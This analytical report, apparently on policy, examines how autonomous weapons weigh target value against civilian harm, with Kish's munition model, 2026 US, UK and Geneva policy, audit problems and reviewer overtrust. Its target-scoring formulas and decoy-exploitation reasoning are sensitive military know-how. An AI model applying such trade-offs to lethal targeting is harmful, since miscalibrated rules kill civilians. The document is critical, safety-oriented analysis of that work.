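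An autonomous weapon makes this harder than decision-support software does, because the person who launches it doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. That person can still judge a limited set of possible attacks in advance. For example, a commander might approve attacks on radars in an empty valley for the next thirty minutes, after concluding that even the worst of them would not cause excessive harm. As the area grows and the search lengthens, that conclusion covers fewer of the attacks the weapon might make. Approving a formula that weighs harm against advantage is an even weaker form of judgment, unless the commander understands which attacks the formula would permit.

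The main reply is that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Heller, a professor of international law, makes this argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Real soldiers suffer from bias, fear, anger and exhaustion, especially in dangerous and uncertain situations where they must judge quickly. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. He would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification".

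He also denies that the weapon makes a decision in the human sense. It carries out rules that people programmed, so in his view the people who chose what kinds of target it would attack have decided to kill. This argument makes the software's formula more important legally. If a designer values a launcher at 10,000 and sets the penalty for mistakenly attacking a bus at 10, the designer has chosen a trade-off that may kill the passengers, even though nobody knew which bus it would be.

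It is fair to compare machines with real soldiers, and machines could do better at tasks such as recognising a missile in flight. Better sensors would also improve the estimates of harm and success, but they can't measure how much civilian harm a given advantage justifies. Software that makes this judgement consistently is an improvement only if the people who wrote the trade-off into it chose well.

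### American and British policy in 2026

Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version, reproduced with comments in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. Scharre notes that the quoted phrase has not changed since the original 2012 directive.

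The 2023 version also requires confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intent. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or ask the operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people are exempt.

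According to Scharre, an approved weapon requires a new review if substantial changes to its algorithms, intended targets or expected environment put it outside the earlier approval. Changing the formula from a product to a weighted sum might well qualify. It is less clear that raising a launcher's value from 100 to 10,000 would, although that could have a much larger effect on what the weapon attacks.

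On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that the revision was to account for AI's fast-changing capabilities. Both articles were published before the early September deadline, so the revised policy may differ from the 2023 wording.

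The Pentagon had already revised its separate doctrine on joint targeting in April. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, is based on Bloomberg's review of the unreleased document. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and it raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, not the future systems discussed in the doctrine.

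British officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". That may be a military reason to change the policy, but it isn't in itself a legal excuse. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it reserved a right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on civilians with measures the Protocol otherwise prohibits. An enemy does not meet that condition merely by letting machines choose targets. Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, Britain would find it hard to check its estimates of expected harm.

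### The Geneva elements and the two-year mandate

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report contains elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether it would be binding.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But under pressure from states including Russia and the United States, the group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the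 group also removed a requirement that a person verify AI-selected targets before a strike.

States already disagree about what the remaining words require. According to another UN transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control. On that reading, a commander could exercise judgement by approving a formula before launch. The ICRC's position suggests a stricter reading, in which the commander must also be able to judge the attacks the formula would produce.

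The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. Anews reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most participating states supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

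The published policy provisions and accounts of the Geneva texts contain no limit on how a weapon may combine the chance of success with the importance of a target, and no rule on whether a low chance must reduce the expected military advantage. The closest is a clause in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, against weapons that significantly change their own mission parameters. That clause could cover software that raises a target's value by itself, but not a value that a designer set too high before launch.

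Article 36 of the Protocol already requires parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A state could use that review to examine the target values and the formula, and check whether the weapon would make the 5% attack beside the flats. The article doesn't require the state to publish its findings.

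## Limits that a high score cannot override

If such a review finds that a weapon would make the 5% attack beside the flats, the state can ask the designers either to raise the penalty for harm in the score or to add a hard limit, a condition that must hold whatever the score is.

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of destroying its target and a 30% chance of striking a false one. The weapon costs 1, and striking a false target carries a penalty of 20. An expected-value rule attacks once the target is worth more than 140. If the designers raise the penalty to 2,000, the rule still attacks once the target is worth more than 12,020. However large a finite penalty is, a valuable enough target will outweigh it. A hard limit could instead forbid every attack with more than a 10% chance of striking a false target, which would block this one whatever the target's value.

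Penalties have a similar weakness when a program learns its attack rule. Engineers often use a penalty that grows with the square of the program's excess over a limit, so a small excess adds almost no penalty. Suppose each extra percentage point of attacks on false targets brings half a point of attacks on real ones, and the penalty is k times the square of the excess. The program then scores highest when it exceeds the limit by 0.25/k points. A larger k shrinks the excess but never removes it. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training programs under constraints, notes that smooth penalties typically match a true limit only if k is infinite. Large values of k can also disrupt training and make the program overly cautious. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit work with a finite k, but only under additional conditions.

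### One munition among false targets

Kish and colleagues quantified a hard limit in a 2005 model of a munition that flies once over a rectangular area in search of a single target. The target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and false targets are scattered at random, 25 on average. The munition attacks the first object that its sensor reports as a target and destroys itself in doing so. The flight therefore ends with an attack on the target, an attack on a false target, or no attack.

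The planner chooses the sensor's threshold. If r is the share of real targets the sensor recognises at that threshold, the share of false targets it mistakes is

f = r / (100 − 99r)

The 100 is a measure of the sensor's quality. A sensor of this quality mistakes about 1% of false targets for real ones if it is set to recognise half of the real targets, 8% if it is set to recognise nine-tenths, and all false targets if it is set to recognise every real one.

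With n false targets on average, the chance that the munition attacks the real target is

r × (1 − e^(−nf)) / (nf)

The fraction is Jacques's formula for reaching the real target before attacking a false one. The researchers first looked for the best fixed threshold without any limit, then for the best one that kept the chance of attacking a false target to 20%:

| | No limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
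| Real targets the sensor recognises | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| False targets it mistakes | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Flights that attack the target | 53.5% | 48.3% |
| Flights that attack a false target | 31.8% | 20% |
| Flights without an attack | 14.7% | 31.7% |

Even without a limit, the best setting is cautious enough to miss more than a quarter of real targets, because a mistaken attack uses up the munition. But it still leaves almost a one-in-three chance of attacking the wrong object. Adding the limit prevents about 12 such attacks in every 100 flights and loses about 5 attacks on the target, which seems a good tradeoff.

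The researchers had a practical reason to limit attacks on false targets. In his dissertation, *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, Kish (2005) asks the reader to imagine the headline after an autonomous vehicle destroys a school bus full of children. He also invents a commander who wants more than a 50% chance of attacking a target and less than a 30% chance of attacking any false target. The commander's analysts find that the vehicle can't meet both demands, so they give him a graph of the best achievable chance of attacking the target for each limit on the chance of a false attack, with one, two, three or five warheads. In *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, Rosario (2007) developed such curves for a single munition and hoped they would help policy makers decide whether to use the weapon.

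The commander could respond to the graph by accepting a 40% chance of a false attack because the target is important. The target's importance would then have outweighed the limit but, unlike with a penalty, a person would have made that choice before the launch, after seeing the risk.

### "Go for broke"

Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change during the flight. Without a limit, the best policy is to start with a strict threshold and attack on weaker and weaker evidence as the search goes on. Shortly before the end, the munition attacks anything it encounters, which the researchers call a "go for broke" tactic.

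The model gives no weight to what a doubtful object might be. As in the simulation by Schumacher and colleagues, further searching is worth less and less as the flight runs out, so by the end the munition gives up almost nothing by attacking. Elapsed time had a similar effect in Gillen's score.

Even with a limit on the whole flight, the best threshold becomes more permissive over time, though less so as the limit tightens. The weapon can therefore attack an object near the end of its route based on evidence that would have been too weak near the start.

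Varying the threshold improved the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4% over the best fixed setting. The researchers left open whether this was worth the added complexity. A designer who cares about the people in the last vehicle on the route has a further reason to fix the threshold, since doing so lowers the chance of attacking the target only slightly and keeps the weapon from attacking more readily near the end of the route.

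### What a 20% limit leaves open

The planner calculates the munition's chance of attacking a false target before the flight, using the sensor's test results and an intelligence estimate of how many false targets there are. The munition doesn't measure this chance itself.

If the area holds twice as many false targets as the planner assumed, the same setting gives about a 35% chance of attacking a false target, higher than the 31.8% the planner would have accepted without a limit at the expected density. The chance of attacking the real target also falls, from 48% to 42%. To keep the chance of attacking a false target to 20% at the higher density, the planner would have to set the sensor to recognise only 36% of real targets, and the munition would attack the real target on only 31% of flights.

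The limit also applies to one munition. If ten munitions search separate areas of this kind, each with an independent 20% chance of attacking a false target, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

On average, two of the ten munitions will attack a false target. To keep the chance of any false attack by the group to 20%, the planner would have to limit each munition's chance to about 2.2%, which would leave each with only about an 8% chance of attacking its own target. Shared errors don't change the average number of false attacks. If all ten munitions always made the same mistake together, the chance of any false attack would be 20%, but all ten would attack false targets when it happened.

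Under the 20% limit, about 29% of the flights that attack strike a false target. This share is higher than 20% because the limit applies to all flights, and almost a third of them end without an attack.

Finally, the limit treats all false targets alike, although Kish's definition covers civilians, decoys and objects of little strategic value. A software change that reduced attacks on decoys but slightly increased attacks on buses could bring the munition within the limit while making it more dangerous to civilians.

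### When a limit selects a bad setting

In another of the model's scenarios, the planner knows roughly where the target is, and the munition searches outwards from that point. Without a limit, the best fixed threshold gives a 61.5% chance of attacking the target and a 38.5% chance of attacking a false target. With a 20% limit, the chance of attacking the target drops to 5.7%.

The flight stays within the limit on false attacks, and the rule applies no penalty below that limit. Yet the munition is more than three times as likely to attack a false target as the real one, and no sensible commander would launch it. If a false attack lowered the score by as much as an attack on the target raised it, this setting would score 5.7 − 20 = −14.3, while never attacking would score zero.

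No fixed penalty would select this setting. If a false attack counts for less than about three attacks on the target, the setting without a limit scores higher. If it counts for more than about 0.3 of an attack on the target, never attacking scores higher. *Position* (2025), which favours constraints over penalties in deep learning, proves with a simple example that sometimes no penalty can reproduce the choice a limit would make. In the munition's case this is more of an advantage, although the paper treats it as a defect of penalties. A designer could reasonably use both, with a limit on false attacks and a penalty for those the limit still allows.

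Much of the loss also comes from the size of the search area. Its radius is ten times the standard deviation of the target's position, so the munition usually passes the target early and then keeps flying over false targets, of which the whole circle contains almost 400. Only a nearly blind sensor can stay within the 20% limit. If the planner cuts the radius to a fifth of that, the researchers' formula gives about a 55% chance of attacking the target under the same limit. Letting the threshold vary had a similar effect in their results, because the best policy was to switch the sensor off partway through the search.

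### Minimum chances of success and identification

Designers have several other limits to choose from. Two that are easy to confuse are a minimum chance of success and a minimum confidence that the object is a real target. Suppose the first is 30% and the second is 90%, and a weapon considers three attacks:

| | Chance that it is a real target | Chance of destroying it if attacked | Chance of success | 30% minimum success | 90% minimum identification |
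|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher in a strong shelter | 100% | 25% | 25% | Blocked | Allowed |
| Possible launcher in the open | 40% | 90% | 36% | Allowed | Blocked |
| Likely launcher in the open | 95% | 80% | 76% | Allowed | Allowed |

A minimum chance of success prevents the weapon from making attacks that its own software rates as unlikely to succeed. On its own, it does little to protect people in a vehicle targeted by mistake. Here it allows an attack that is probably on the wrong target, even though it blocks one that would probably just fail.

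A minimum confidence in identification protects those people more directly. If the software's confidence is well calibrated, a 90% minimum means at most one attack in ten, on average, strikes a false target. But the minimum doesn't limit the number of attacks, so 200 attacks could include 20 mistakes. Correctly recognising an object, such as a petrol station, also doesn't establish that it is a military objective.

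### A cap on target value

Capping a target's value sets a minimum break-even probability. With a weapon cost of 1 and a value cap of 100, that minimum is 1%.

A cap can also guarantee a minimum confidence in identification if the designers assign a harm value to attacking a false target. With a harm value of 900 and a cap of 100, a weapon that is certain to destroy whatever it attacks must be more than 90% sure of its identification. If someone later halves the harm value to 450, the required confidence falls to 82%, even though the cap is unchanged. A bonus for attacking quickly would also lower the required confidence.

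The cap also has a military drawback. A target worth 200 and one worth 1,000 both count as 100, so the software will choose whichever is easier to destroy.

### Bounds on area, time and number of attacks

Some limits work without the weapon having to recognise anything. Its clock can end the search after thirty minutes, its navigation can keep it inside a boundary, and a counter can stop it after one attack. With a limit of one attack, even a weapon that misidentifies every object can strike only one wrong target. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, lists geographical boundaries, time limits and remote deactivation among the measures that can reduce the risk of such weapons. Remote deactivation requires a working radio link.

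*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how the US military has relied on such limits. Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, uses the example of LOCAAS, a munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search a 62-square-mile area. The tests succeeded, but according to Work, the munition never entered service because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the area or duration of the search grew.

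These limits fail in different ways. An opponent who sends false satellite signals can move a weapon outside its boundary without the software detecting it. Civilians can enter the area after the planner has checked it. A boundary on targets doesn't control where a missed shot lands, so a drone that aims at a launcher just inside the line may hit a house just outside it. A limit of one attack per weapon still allows a hundred drones to make a hundred attacks.

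### Excluding places and kinds of object

A designer can also rule out particular places, such as hospitals or towns, and particular kinds of object. Excluding a place works as long as the map is right and the weapon locates itself accurately. The map may not show, for example, a hospital that moved into a school last week.

Excluding a kind of object is less reliable, because the weapon has to recognise the object first. A rule against attacking buses doesn't protect a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher. A list of permitted targets is safer than a list of forbidden ones, since the weapon should ignore anything that isn't on it. Work says that US autonomous weapons use such lists. But recognition software that must give every object one of its known labels may still label an unfamiliar farm machine as the permitted target it most resembles.

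Exclusion works best where the target is unlike everything around it. CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not respond to surface ships. In Work's view, the risk of an unintended attack was extremely low, because there were no civilian objects under the sea and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Tanks that share a road with lorries are not separated in this way.

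The ICRC wants every state to be bound by a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. According to Anews, the ICRC called for this ban in a statement after the November 2026 conference, along with restrictions on other autonomous weapons. A weapon allowed to attack only vehicles could still kill the people inside them, but it wouldn't have to judge whether someone on foot was a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

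### Holding fire by default

A weapon holds fire by default if it attacks only when it has confirmed every condition. If its camera is blocked, its position is lost or a reading is missing, it doesn't attack. Similarly, the Pentagon requires a weapon to stop or request an operator's input if it can't keep to its approved time and area.

Requiring confirmation guards against failures that the software can detect, but not against cases where the software is wrong but reports high confidence. An opponent can also make the weapon useless by jamming whatever it needs for confirmation, although wasted drones are usually a smaller harm than mistaken attacks.

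Asking an operator requires a radio link. Work notes that a link would have solved LOCAAS's problem but would have added cost and a new weakness an enemy could exploit. Without a link, the weapon has to return to base or destroy itself somewhere safe. Air defence designers also have to consider that holding fire may let a missile through.

### A limit on an estimate is only as good as the estimate

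These limits differ mainly in how much the weapon has to estimate. A limit on the number of attacks only requires the weapon to count them, while a geographic boundary depends on its navigation. A minimum confidence in target identification depends on recognition software, which may encounter objects, weather and decoys that its developers never tested. The program applies this minimum as strictly as the other limits, but if the software's confidence is wrongly high, the weapon can meet the minimum and still attack something the limit was meant to rule out.

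If a weapon's minimum confidence is set on a test range, a larger share of the targets that meet it will be false wherever false targets are more common than in the tests.

In the 2005 model, a planner who distrusts the estimated density of false targets can leave a margin for error by setting the sensor for twice as many. If the original estimate is right, the munition's chance of attacking a false target falls from 20% to 11%, but its chance of attacking the real one also falls, from 48% to 33%. Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on how good the intelligence is.

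Blanchard and colleagues suggest judging a risk by its likelihood and severity and also by the strength of the knowledge behind those estimates, including data quality and how far experts agree. A designer could apply the same idea to a weapon by requiring 90% confidence where tests have covered similar terrain and forbidding attacks where they haven't. The weapon would still need a reliable way to identify which kind of terrain it was in, so it may be better for a person to make that judgment before launch.

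### Deveraux's framework

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a proposal published by the US Army War College, would leave most limits on autonomous weapons to the people planning each mission. Deveraux argues that Pentagon policy covers the development of these weapons in detail but gives too little guidance on their use. The framework has four parts: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Operators would need training and a formal qualification. Policy would specify which commanders may release which weapons. Units would have to report and investigate unintended attacks.

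Deveraux divides the restrictions into two levels. The Pentagon could forbid some uses outright, such as attacks on people, on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, or over dense cities. Planning staffs would then work through a checklist for each mission, covering flight paths, the attack area, how long the weapon may operate without human contact, and which targets it may attack in each phase. They would also explain why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for instance because the enemy is jamming communications.

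Most of these restrictions concern places, times and kinds of target, so a commander can understand them without studying the software. They are also easier to check than a formula, though an engineer still has to prove that the weapon obeys them.

Restrictions are weaker when they depend on context the weapon can't see. In one of Deveraux's hypothetical missions, drones watch a supply route and may attack when three or more vehicles are present. That is a sensible description of a military convoy if only the enemy uses the road, but three aid lorries would also fit it. The restriction protects civilians only if the planners know that none use the road, and keep checking while the drones are in the air.

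The framework also puts few limits on the rule a weapon uses to decide when to attack. Two weapons could satisfy the same checklist even though one attacks at 90% confidence and the other at 10%. Adding a minimum confidence in identification to the checklist would fix much of this problem.

### Do rigid limits cost too many justified attacks?

Deveraux writes that a rule allowing autonomous weapons to attack only easily recognised targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, would answer the most pressing international concerns but make the weapons less useful. He prefers to forbid specific actions and let commanders judge the rest. He also argues that attackers need less certainty when an enemy is overrunning a position than when they plan an attack in advance near civilians.

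Work makes a related objection to requiring live human supervision in every case. One American bomb releases 40 small munitions that each find and attack an armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. He warns that the requirement could lead commanders to use unguided weapons, which may harm more civilians. This is a good argument against requiring live supervision, but a much weaker one against a boundary or a minimum confidence, because the weapon can apply those without an operator.

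Some limits forbid attacks that almost anyone would accept. For example, a 30% minimum chance of success would stop a ship from firing its last shot at an incoming missile if that shot had a 5% chance of success. Fitting the limits to the task avoids this problem. An air defence system can have no minimum chance of success and still require strong evidence that the object is a missile and not a friendly aircraft.

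The military loss also varies. For the munition in the 2005 model, the loss from the 20% limit was about 5 percentage points in the first scenario and 56 in the one with a roughly known position, where a smaller search area would have recovered most of it. Armies have their own reasons to accept some loss, too. Kish and colleagues considered a low rate of false attacks crucial to making autonomous operation acceptable to the people who would have to use the weapons.

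The hardest case is Deveraux's desperate defender. A commander who expects to be overrun can approve a lower minimum confidence in a particular area for the next hour and answer for that decision afterwards. It would be far riskier to let the software lower the minimum whenever it estimated that the situation was desperate, because a high enough estimate could then justify attacking almost anything.

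## Why such rules are hard to audit

A commander who lowers a weapon's minimum confidence for an hour can answer for that decision only if someone can find out what the weapon did under the lower threshold. An auditor can examine an attack rule before use, in tests, or after a particular attack, and each kind of audit needs different evidence.

| Audit | What it can establish | Evidence it needs |
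|---|---|---|
| Of the written rule, before use | Which attacks the formula allows for given estimates | The formula, values, weights, thresholds and limits, and who approved them |
| Of behaviour, in tests | How often the weapon attacks real and false targets in the test conditions | Many representative trials, with the true identity of every object, including those the weapon left alone |
| Of a single attack, afterwards | Why the weapon attacked this object | The stored inputs and calculations, and independent evidence of what it hit |

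Auditors can see from the formula whether a target's importance alone is enough to pass the threshold. They need tests to measure how often the system will misclassify a bus on camera as a launcher, and the results apply only to the kinds of buses and weather tested.

Even a simple formula can surprise the people who wrote it. In their US Air Force thesis, *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Cheney and King (2020) simulated small unarmed aircraft that search an area and take a second look at possible targets. Their rule resembles Gillen's. Each aircraft adds up six factors, such as its distance from the target and its remaining fuel, and leaves its search pattern if the total passes a threshold. In one version, closeness counted for too much and the threshold was too low, so the aircraft kept leaving the pattern to inspect whatever they had just found.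 When the threshold was too high, they never left it. Although the researchers had all the code, they found these problems by watching the flight paths on a screen.

### Two faults that look the same

Suppose two drones each cost 1, and tests show that both attack whenever the true chance of success is above 1%. The first drone's software estimates the chance correctly and values the target at 100. The second drone's software values the target at only 50, but it estimates every chance at twice its true size. When the true chance is 1.5%, the two calculations are:

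| | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | 1.5% | 3% |
| Target value | 100 | 50 |
| Expected gain before the drone's cost | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Decision | Attack | Attack |

If a drone decides whether to attack by multiplying the target's value by the estimated probability of success, doubling the value and halving the probability leaves the product unchanged, so the drone makes the same decision. An observer who sees only the drone's decisions therefore can't tell whether it overestimates its chance of success or places a higher value on the target.

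The two faults need different remedies. Suppose the designers want a drone to attack only when its chance of success is above 2%, and an auditor fixes the second drone by halving its target value to 25. The drone now behaves as they wanted, but once engineers correct its probability estimates, it will hold fire whenever the chance of success is below 4%.

Watching more attacks wouldn't help, because the results would show the true chance of success more exactly, but not the chance the software had estimated. An auditor with the drone's internal records could read the estimate. One with access to the software could also enter a probability directly. If the auditor entered 1.5%, the first drone would attack and the second would hold fire.

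### How many trials an audit needs

If an attack has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that twenty in a row fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Other true chances would make twenty failures more or less likely:

| True chance of success | Chance of twenty straight failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 1% | 82% |

Twenty failures in a row are only a little more than twice as likely if the true chance of success is 1% than if it is 5%. An auditor would need 59 failures in a row to reject the 5% estimate with 95% confidence. The auditor would also learn little from one success in twenty attacks, since that result is compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

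Mistaken attacks should be much rarer than failures, so measuring them takes more trials. Suppose the developers must show that the weapon attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the false targets it encounters. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of n trials without a mistake would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% after 2,995 trials, so about 3,000 trials without a mistake are enough for 95% confidence. If one mistake occurs, the developers need about 4,700 trials. Even a weapon that attacks only one in 2,000 false targets, half the limit, would get through 3,000 trials without a mistake just 22% of the time.

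The trials have to resemble the cases the weapon will meet. Suppose the developers fly it past 30 civilian vehicles a hundred times each, and it never attacks. If the software tends to make the same mistake about the same vehicle every time, they have in effect 30 observations, not 3,000. Those 30 observations show, with 95% confidence, only that the weapon would attack fewer than about one in ten similar vehicles. The result may no longer hold after a software update.

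Driverless cars have the same problem. Cheney and King quote a 2016 RAND report which found that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that they are reliable. Weapons get far less practice in realistic conditions.

Simulated trials are inexpensive, but they can only test what the simulator represents. In Cheney and King's simulation, a random draw determined whether the sensor identified each object correctly, at error rates based on figures the researchers entered. A million simulated flights would measure those figures very accurately but would not show how a real camera performs.

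### Too many combinations

Taşdemir and Atan's network scores aircraft on 26 criteria. If an auditor tries only a low and a high value of each, there are 2²⁶, or 67,108,864, combinations. A computer can score them all quickly, but simulating the resulting missions takes much longer. One of Cheney and King's single-aircraft missions took 8 seconds in a fast simulator and 8 minutes in a more detailed one. At those speeds, one computer would need about 17 years to run every combination once in the fast simulator, or about 1,000 years in the detailed one. Those runs would not test any values between low and high.

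Testers run only some of the possible combinations of factors and assume that a few factors, and simple interactions between them, explain most of the results. Cheney and King did this with six factors, including search speed and the number of false targets, and fitted curved surfaces to the results. Their models passed the usual statistical checks. They then ran one new two-aircraft mission in each of three environments. In the middle environment, the models predicted the area searched to within 1%, but they predicted that the aircraft would correctly confirm 57% of the targets, and the actual figure was 20%.

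A single mission can differ from the average by chance, so this doesn't show that the model was wrong. But the assumption is less safe for a weapon than for a search aircraft, because an auditor is often looking for a rare combination of conditions that leads to a terrible decision, and a test plan with few runs may never include it.

### Which numbers change the decision

Sensitivity analysis asks how far each number would have to move to change a decision. In the earlier example with a harm of 10 for striking a false target, the expected value was +1, so the weapon attacked. Each of the five figures behind that result could move some way before the decision changed:

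| | Figure used | Figure at which the attack only breaks even | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 4% | −20% |
| Target value | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Chance of striking a false target | 30% | 40% | +33% |
| Harm of striking a false target | 10 | 13.3 | +33% |
| Cost of the weapon | 1 | 2 | +100% |

The price of the weapon could be wrong by half without changing the decision, so an auditor should spend more time on the chance of success and the value of the target. Worryingly, it would take thousands of attacks to reliably tell a 5% chance of success from a 4% chance.

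Testing one number at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. In this example, the weapon still attacks if any one of the five figures changes by 10%. But if all five change by 10% in the direction that favours holding fire, the expected value falls to 4.05 − 1.1 − 3.63 = −0.68, and the weapon holds fire.

The method also misses interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a weapon that costs 1 has a 3% chance of destroying a target worth 10, and there are no false targets. The expected gain is 0.3, which is less than the cost, so the weapon holds fire. Doubling either the chance or the value raises the gain to 0.6, still below the cost. If the two increases simply added up, doubling both would give 0.9, and the weapon would still hold fire. The actual gain is 1.2, so it attacks.

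A better method is to vary all the numbers together at random, thousands of times, within ranges that the experts consider plausible, and count how often the decision changes. The auditor has to repeat this for many kinds of target, because a weight that makes no difference to one decision may determine another. If the software rescales each factor by the highest value among the targets being compared, the auditor also has to test groups of targets, because adding one target can reverse the order of the others.

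### Opponents who study the rule

An opponent can investigate the rule too, and its task is easier than the auditor's because it only has to learn what attracts an attack, without separating the target value from the probability estimate. It can learn this by putting out different objects and seeing which ones the weapons hit.

A low break-even probability makes a weapon easy to deceive. Suppose a weapon costs 1, destroying a launcher is worth 100, and the weapon has an even chance of destroying whatever it attacks. With no penalty for mistakes, it will attack any object with an estimated chance of more than 2% of being a launcher, so a decoy needs to look only slightly like one. If a decoy costs 0.1, the attacker loses ten times as much as the opponent each time a weapon destroys one. Weapons that miss also endanger people living nearby.

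Decoys already hinder Project Maven, the US military's software for finding targets in images, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. ARI, an American policy group, warned in April 2026 that opponents would also corrupt training data, alter what sensors detect and jam communications. Small changes in the input can alter the output of such software, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), a report on a congressional hearing that September.

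If a government published the rule, outside experts could check it, but an opponent could design decoys to exploit it. Keeping it secret offers limited protection, since specialists have already read code from Russian drones found in Ukraine. A designer could make a threshold harder to discover by varying it randomly between flights. An auditor could then reconstruct a decision only if the weapon had recorded the threshold it used. Inspectors with security clearance could examine a secret rule, but the public would have to trust their conclusions.

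### People as auditors

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026 that humans make the decisions and "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A person who approves each proposal is in effect auditing individual attacks before they happen. How much this check adds depends on the time and information the person has.

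General Kurilla, the former head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), described a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, ABC 17 News reported. The then head of the agency that runs Maven gave a faster rate of about 1,000 targets chosen or dismissed in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to Airwars. At that rate, spending five minutes on each target would take more than 80 people working at once. Working out how long anyone actually spent on a target would also require knowing how many people shared the work.

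ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to stop an attack that looks obviously wrong, but not to check where an estimate came from. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars described spending 20 seconds on each target proposed by the Lavender software, and having "zero added-value as a human".

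Reviewers may also defer to software even when they have time to disagree. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated task. A robot or an on-screen agent then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more.

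These experiments show that deference is a real risk, and the second suggests that training may reduce it. But the participants were members of the public making decisions without real consequences, so the results don't establish ARI's broader claim that supervision collapses under realistic conditions.

A total score can make the reviewer's job harder by hiding its parts. In the earlier weighted sum, the launcher with a 5% chance of success scored 0.68. A target with an importance of 0.59 and a 90% chance of success would get the same score. A reviewer who sees only "0.68" can't tell an attack that will almost certainly fail from one that will probably succeed. Showing both estimates would easily fix this, as long as the reviewer has time to read them.

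Approval rates are weak evidence of whether reviewers are paying attention. If 98 of every 100 proposals are sound, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. An army could insert proposals with known errors during exercises and count how many its reviewers catch.

### What happened to the record of a 2024 strike

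A claim that circulated in 2026 suggests the Pentagon may be unable to audit such attacks afterwards. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) wrote that the US Department of War, when asked about AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI was used. The original statement, from a CENTCOM spokesperson, concerned only one strike. Airwars and The Independent published it on 10 March 2026 after a joint investigation.

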